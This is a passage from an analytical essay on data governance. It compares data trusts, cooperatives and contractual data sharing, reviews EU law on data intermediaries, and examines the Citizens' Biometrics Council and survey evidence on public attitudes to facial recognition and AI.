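Members' interests may also conflict. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, pooled ride-hailing drivers' data to help them earn more, but drivers in the same city compete for the same passengers.

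A cooperative's board can also sell it. In 2020 the board of Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian retailer with five million members, sold the business to an American private-equity company after years of poor results. British law restricts such sales in some circumstances, but many companies would want to buy the members' records held by a failing data cooperative.

### Data-sharing contracts

The third form suits organisations that want to share data with each other. They agree on a purpose and on who may have access and on what terms, and often appoint an independent data steward to enforce the rules. They can do this through contracts alone or set up a company, which can employ staff and change the rules more easily. The people the data describes are usually not parties to the agreement. They keep their rights under the GDPR, but normally cannot sue if one organisation breaks its promise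 to another.

UK Biobank, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's examples, is a charity that holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers. Researchers apply to UK Biobank, which decides who gets access. They explain what they want to study and pay enough to cover the costs. They must publish their findings and return the results for others to use.

UK Biobank still operates, but in April 2026 its staff found volunteers' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. The chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that the data had come from researchers at three academic institutions, all of which had signed contracts to keep it secure. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone had bought anything. The data did not include names or addresses, but UK Biobank has warned that others could identify participants who post their family histories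 online (Insurance Journal, *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach*, 2026).

UK Biobank suspended the institutions and researchers involved. It also paused everyone's access while it limited the size of files that researchers could export from its platform. Cutting off access punishes a researcher but does not recover the copies. The Next Web reported that an investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks through the code-sharing site GitHub. Technical limits on exports probably protect the volunteers better than the contract does.

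### Which form moves the most power?

The working group retold the Greenfields story for all three forms, which makes it easier to compare how much power each would move from companies to people. In the trust version, a trustee owes loyalty to the pupils and parents and can use their rights against the company. In the cooperative version, pupils and parents vote on what data the schools share and why. This gives them a more direct say than the trust does, but mostly over data the schools already have, and it puts less pressure on the company.

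In the contractual version, the schools and data providers can set up a company and become its members. The rules take account of pupils and parents, who are not members.

Of the three forms, a working data trust would shift the most power and a contract the least. But in 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute said that data trusts still needed testing, while cooperatives and contracts were already in use. Organisations join data-sharing agreements because they expect to benefit, and they can refuse terms that would reduce their power, so the forms that companies find easiest to accept are likely to spread first.

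### Can small institutions change a concentrated market?

Jathan Sadowski, who studies the politics of technology, argues that small intermediaries will fail or be bought as long as markets stay concentrated. The Good Data, for example, failed. Defenders can reply that new institutions were only one part of Pavel's programme, alongside interoperability, data-sharing mandates and stronger enforcement. This is a fair reading, but it implies that intermediaries need the other measures to succeed. A cooperative founded today would still depend on the big companies' app stores and browsers.

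In 2019 the American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related idea, Jack Balkin's proposal to treat platforms themselves as "information fiduciaries" with a duty of loyalty to their users. They doubted that a company such as Facebook could be loyal to its users when it already owes loyalty to its shareholders, who profit from advertising based on users' data. They also warned that fiduciary status might entrench dominant platforms by drawing attention away from their size and business model. Balkin replied that governments could both impose such duties and enforce competition law.

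An independent data trustee largely escapes this criticism because they do not work for the platform, but the same problem arises if a company pays for the trust. The working group imagines a bank sponsoring a data trust for its customers to show how seriously it takes its ethical responsibilities. The group insists that the bank and the trust would be strictly separate, but a trustee who relies on the bank's money has a reason not to upset it. Such an arrangement comes close to what Kind described in 2020 as ethics washing.

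Jef Ausloos, Alexandra Giannopoulou and Jill Toh warn that powerful interests may capture intermediaries, and that data use can harm whole groups. Group harm is a problem for any body that answers only to its members. For example, if a trust lets an insurer study its members' health records, the insurer may learn to predict illness in people who never joined and to whom the trustee owes no duty.

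RadicalxChange has proposed "data coalitions" as a more forceful form of collective bargaining. Members would give a coalition exclusive rights over, say, their browsing data, and a new public board would stop companies from getting that data any other way. Companies would have to negotiate for the data, but people outside the coalition would still have no say, and the scheme would need new legislation.

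### Pilots and the Data Governance Act

In 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative, a British research programme, funded three pilots, which involved family doctors' patient records, a study of children born in Scotland, and the residents of Brixham, a town in Devon. In *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024) found that most of the participatory schemes they could identify were data trusts, but that the various models were still largely theoretical or untested over time. People who had set up or studied such schemes described a lack of staff and long-term funding, and power remained with large companies. The most mature work was in health, where patients were already used to being consulted.

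The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, was meant to build confidence in data intermediaries. Providers of data intermediation services must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and they cannot use the data for their own purposes. A provider that serves individuals must act in their best interests. The act also created a register of "data altruism" organisations, non-profit bodies that collect donated data for the public good.

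These rules partly address Khan and Pozen's concern about divided loyalty, but they rule out an obvious source of income. According to a 2026 negotiating text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, an evaluation found that the act defined intermediaries poorly and was too strict on providers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to repeal the act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes how the act's provisions would move into the Data Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use the official EU label.

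EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the package would shift control towards companies that hold data, and warns that the label could become meaningless. That danger is real, since the label's value depends on the duties attached to it. But strict duties do little for the public if hardly anyone can afford to run an intermediary under them.

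The act was still in force in early December 2026. Two parliamentary committees proposed new rules on intermediaries in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed on their position in October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides will then negotiate.

### Data for training AI

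Contractual schemes already supply data for AI. In 2025, researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and partner institutes published Delphi-2M, a model that estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases. They trained it on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. Data trusts are still experimental. In 2024, the London gallery Serpentine and the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded choirs around Britain to train AI models and tried out a data trust to govern the recordings.

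The Digital Omnibus could weaken intermediaries' position with AI developers. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states want to let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. A developer that can use the data anyway has little reason to negotiate with a trust or cooperative. But people would keep a right to object, and a trustee who could object for a million people would have bargaining power. It is unclear whether European law would let people delegate that right, a question data trusts have faced from the start.

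## The Citizens' Biometrics Council and surveys of public attitudes

Most people will never join a data cooperative, but decisions about data still affect them. The last of the four interventions that Pavel proposed in 2022 was to involve the public in technology policy, for two reasons. Policymakers get better evidence of how a technology affects people's lives and what people value. The policy also becomes more legitimate, because the people it affects have had a say in it. A survey can supply the evidence, but it isn't enough to make a policy legitimate, because people have little reason to accept a decision that their answers could never have changed.

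### Five levels of participation

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) sorts methods of public participation by how much power they give people. The scheme goes back to a "ladder" that the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published in 1969.

| Level | What the public can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Find out how an organisation uses data | Helsinki and Amsterdam published registers of the algorithms they use |
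| Consult | Give views, which the organisation may or may not follow | CityVerve, a project that put networked sensors around Manchester, drew 1,000 people to workshops |
| Involve | Study a question with experts and give advice | The Danish Board of Technology brought citizens and experts together and sent the citizens' reports to parliament |
| Collaborate | Negotiate over how a project works | The Wellcome Trust set out to design a mental health databank with young people in India, South Africa and Britain |
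| Empower | Make the decisions | Members of Salus Coop, a health data cooperative in Barcelona, helped write the licence that researchers must accept |

Arnstein dismissed consultation as tokenism, but the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks that informing or consulting people may be enough when a use of data already has wide support. Examples of the highest levels of participation were rare in 2021. These levels also demand more time and knowledge from people, so they can give power to those with free time.

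### How the Council worked

Police in London and South Wales began testing facial recognition in public places in 2016. In 2019 the institute called for a moratorium on the technology in a post by Kind, then surveyed the public. Most respondents wanted limits on police use, but their answers did not show in detail what they would accept or why. To find out, the institute set up a citizens' jury, a small, varied group of members of the public who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes how it went.

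A market research agency looked for 60 people, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester. It chose them for variety in age, ethnicity, disability, income, attitudes to data and several other characteristics. Some dropped out because of Covid and the organisers replaced some of them, leaving 50 who took part in most of the workshops. The institute paid them for their time. It also ran three smaller groups for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, who suggested topics beforehand and commented on the findings. At least one person from each of these groups also sat on the Council.

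The workshops took 60 hours between February and October 2020, first over whole weekends and then, after lockdown, in short Zoom sessions. Members questioned a Metropolitan Police officer, a campaigner from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, staff from two technology companies and officials from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Between talks, they discussed the evidence in small groups with professional facilitators.

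Members repeatedly asked who benefits from biometrics. They had few worries about unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. They were more doubtful about a gym that had replaced its membership cards with facial recognition, since the convenience was small and the gym now held sensitive data. They disagreed about policing. Some would give up some privacy for safety, while one member wondered whether attending a climate protest could put someone on a watchlist. They also doubted, as Kind later did, that consent means much when people who refuse have to queue or go without the service.

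The experts asked what would change if the technology never made a mistake. Most members thought little would change, because an accurate system would still pose risks and need safeguards, much as Kind had argued in her 2020 essay. Other members wanted perfect accuracy before anyone used the technology.

Small groups wrote about 30 recommendations, and the Council did not try to agree on all of them. Members called for:

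- a new law on biometrics, with penalties that could include prison
- one independent body with real powers, in place of several overlapping ones
- an ethics committee, drawn from across society, to assess every use
- no large-scale use until the law was in place
- a choice to opt in when a private company wants to use biometrics
- deletion of people's data once they leave a gym or bank

The recommendations on accuracy show the limits of the exercise. One group asked for 99 per cent accuracy in police systems and 95 per cent elsewhere, and another asked for 100 per cent. None of the recommendations defined accuracy. If 99 per cent means that a camera wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in every hundred, scanning 10,000 innocent people will produce about 100 false alerts, surely more than the group had in mind. The recommendation reflects how much errors worried people, but a regulator could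 not adopt it as a technical standard.

### What happened to the recommendations

While the Council met, the barrister Matthew Ryder led a legal review for the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to the institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), Ryder found the law on biometrics fragmented, unclear and unfit for purpose. Data protection law, for example, gives biometric data its strongest protection only when someone uses the data to identify a person. An employer whose software guesses applicants' moods from their faces, without identifying them, is subject to weaker rules. Ryder recommended a new statutory framework and a national Biometrics Ethics Board.

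In June 2022, the institute drew on both projects to call for an act of Parliament covering public bodies and private companies. A new regulator would set standards of accuracy and decide, before certain systems came into use, whether each was proportionate. Until then, the institute wanted a moratorium on using biometrics to identify people in publicly accessible places.

That last demand matches the views of the Council members who opposed large-scale use until there was legislation. It matches less closely the views of another group, which thought that scanning crowds outside a railway station "seems ok". The Council had not reached a consensus, so the institute had to choose among the Council's recommendations, and chose ones close to the position it had held since 2019.

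The Council's most direct influence was on the regulator, the ICO. In November 2022 the ICO presented its plans for guidance on biometrics to 30 of the original members in three online workshops. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) reports that members were pleased to find their earlier concerns about bias, consent and transparency in the plans, but doubted that the ICO could enforce the guidance. Several thought a fine of a few million pounds would mean nothing to a very large company, and 25 of the 29 who answered said that binding rules mattered more than guidance. The ICO published its draft in August 2023 and said that the Council had helped it frame what the law expects of organisations.

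Only Parliament can make the binding rules that members wanted. On 4 November 2026, the British government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to create a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, with a single independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that this body could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology, and that systems will need independent tests for bias.

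In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page criticised the government's consultation for leaving out private companies. The government now plans a separate code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. This code is narrower than the Council wanted, since it wouldn't obviously cover the gym.

None of this was law by mid-November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He asked who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable. The Council had proposed in 2021 that an ethics committee with members from across society should decide this. On 25 November, MPs also began to examine how the police use new technology, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New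 inquiry* (2026).

How much the Council influenced the government's plan is unclear. Its main recommendations included a new law and a single watchdog. But Ryder wanted a new law too, and the Court of Appeal had found "fundamental deficiencies" in the existing rules in August 2020, before the Council had finished. In the introduction to its response, the Home Office credits its own consultation, survey and discussions with under-represented groups. The government has not followed the advice to legislate before large-scale use. It has spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist.

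### What the surveys found

The 2019 survey, *Beyond face value*, asked 4,000 British adults about facial recognition. It found that 55 per cent wanted the government to limit police use, and about three quarters were uncomfortable with commercial uses, such as in supermarkets or hiring. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) concludes that most people support the technology when it has a clear public benefit and proper safeguards, but don't trust private companies to use it ethically.

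In 2020 the institute and Understanding Patient Data, a group that promotes public discussion of health records, published a survey of 2,095 people about NHS data. About three quarters thought the public should be involved in decisions about how the health service uses the data. This is the most direct support in the surveys for Kind's case, but agreeing takes little effort. The result doesn't show how many people would give up a weekend to take part, or whether they would want the public's view to override a doctor's.

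The institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, then ran a broader survey of more than 4,000 adults, published in 2023. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reports that people saw 11 of 17 uses of AI as beneficial. Nine in ten saw detecting the risk of cancer as beneficial, but 55 per cent were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants. People with degrees, and people who felt better informed about technology, were less likely than others to see facial recognition as beneficial. This counts against the idea that the public would stop worrying if it understood the technology better.

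The two institutes repeated the survey with about 3,500 people for a report in 2025, after Kind had left. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 per cent, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. For uses of AI that appeared in both surveys, concern grew while people's views of the benefits stayed about the same. The surveys can't show why. Chatbots became widely popular between the two surveys, but news stories about their faults also became common.

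In 2026 Kind, as Australia's Privacy Commissioner, launched another survey, in which 4 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies. The result suggests that distrust of the industry extends beyond Britain, although the figure is not directly comparable with the British ones.

The British government's survey seems at first to contradict the institute's. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* covers research in England and Wales that began in January 2025. According to the Home Office, 88 per cent of people thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects. For retrospective facial recognition, which compares an image from an earlier event with stored photographs, the figure was 97 per cent.

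Opinion may have shifted since 2019, but the difference in wording could explain much of the gap. "At least sometimes acceptable" includes people who would allow the technology only to catch a murderer. They would also want limits on police use, so they could be in both the 55 per cent and the 88 per cent. A minister arguing for more cameras and a campaigner arguing for fewer can therefore both quote accurate figures.

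### What a survey can show that a jury cannot

A random sample of 4,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 55 per cent is good evidence that a majority held that view. Real samples are never perfectly random, but pollsters can correct for some of the differences between the sample and the population. They can also compare groups within the sample and repeat the same questions years later. The Council can't do any of this. Its vote of 25 to 4 for rules over guidance shows what those 29 people thought after long study, but it can't be used to estimate what percentage of the country would agree.

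A jury can show what people think once they know more, and which considerations change their minds. Few people answering a questionnaire have thought about what happens to their fingerprint when they leave a gym. Members of the Council had time to identify that problem and propose a rule for it. Paul Wiles, a former Biometrics Commissioner who spoke to the Council, similarly said that people need a public debate before they can reach an informed view.

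But a jury becomes less like the public as it learns more. Council members said they would have known little about biometrics without the workshops. Their recommendations are a guess at what other people would want if they had also spent 60 hours on the subject. The best way to use both methods is probably to have a jury work out the options and then use a survey to test them.

### Objections to public participation

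The organisers of a jury can steer it without meaning to. The institute already wanted a moratorium when it set up the Council, and it chose the speakers and much of the evidence. It responds that it printed the recommendations in members' own words, had an outside firm evaluate the process, and took advice from a group that included the police and a company selling biometric technology. The results are a better defence, because a jury that merely repeated its organisers' views would not have been so divided about policing.

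Recruiting a varied group does not guarantee that everyone's concerns get equal time, and some bias came from the members themselves. People in the LGBTQI+ group noticed that the Council talked much more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people, perhaps because the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news.

Participation is also slow and expensive. The Council was meant to last about three months but took nine because of the pandemic. In 2022 each returning member received £130 for about five hours of workshops, which comes to £3,900 for 30 people, not counting facilitators and staff. That is a small sum for a national regulator, but no government could hold workshops like these for every decision about data. Bringing back an existing group helps because its members already know the subject. The three sessions with the ICO took less than three weeks.

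A more serious danger is participation washing, which means consulting the public for show, with no effect on the decision. In Toronto, the public agency Waterfront Toronto partnered with Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to develop part of the city. Sidewalk Labs offered a data trust to reassure residents, but the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the agency should have asked residents what they expected before entering the partnership. Sidewalk Labs later abandoned the project.

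English courts apply the Gunning principles, which require a public body to consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information and time, and conscientiously consider what they say. A body that has already made up its mind can lose in court. But a body that listens carefully can still do as it planned, so the principles protect people's chance to persuade it without giving them power over the result. Pavel would also expect policymakers to address citizens' recommendations directly, which would at least make it embarrassing to ignore them without a reason.

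Finally, Britain already has an elected Parliament to speak for the public. Voters can't remove members of a citizens' jury as they can MPs, and it is not obvious why 50 people recruited by an agency should have special influence over the law. The usual reply is that people vote for a party's whole programme, and hardly anyone chooses a party for its policy on facial recognition. British police also used the technology for years without a specific law, so for much of that time Parliament had made no clear decision for a jury to undermine.

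From 1986 to 2011 the Danish Board of Technology had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technology. Its citizens' panels advised against public funding for food irradiation and genetic modification, and parliament endorsed the advice. The panels had influence, but elected politicians made the decisions. Politicians ended the arrangement in 2011.

The citizens' assemblies that Pavel proposes would work in much the same way. A varied group of people would meet for day-long workshops over several months, question experts and advise the government on a new law. The government and Parliament would still decide, so the objection about elections is a weak one against the assemblies.

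This objection has more force against Pavel's boldest suggestion, which is to choose members of the public by lottery for panels that oversee dominant technology companies. One point in the suggestion's favour is that such a panel would mostly check company executives, whom the public did not elect either. But Pavel doesn't say whether a panel could overrule a company. If it could not, the company might use it for participation washing. If it could, a few people chosen by chance would have power over services that millions use, and somebody would need the authority to remove them if they misused it.
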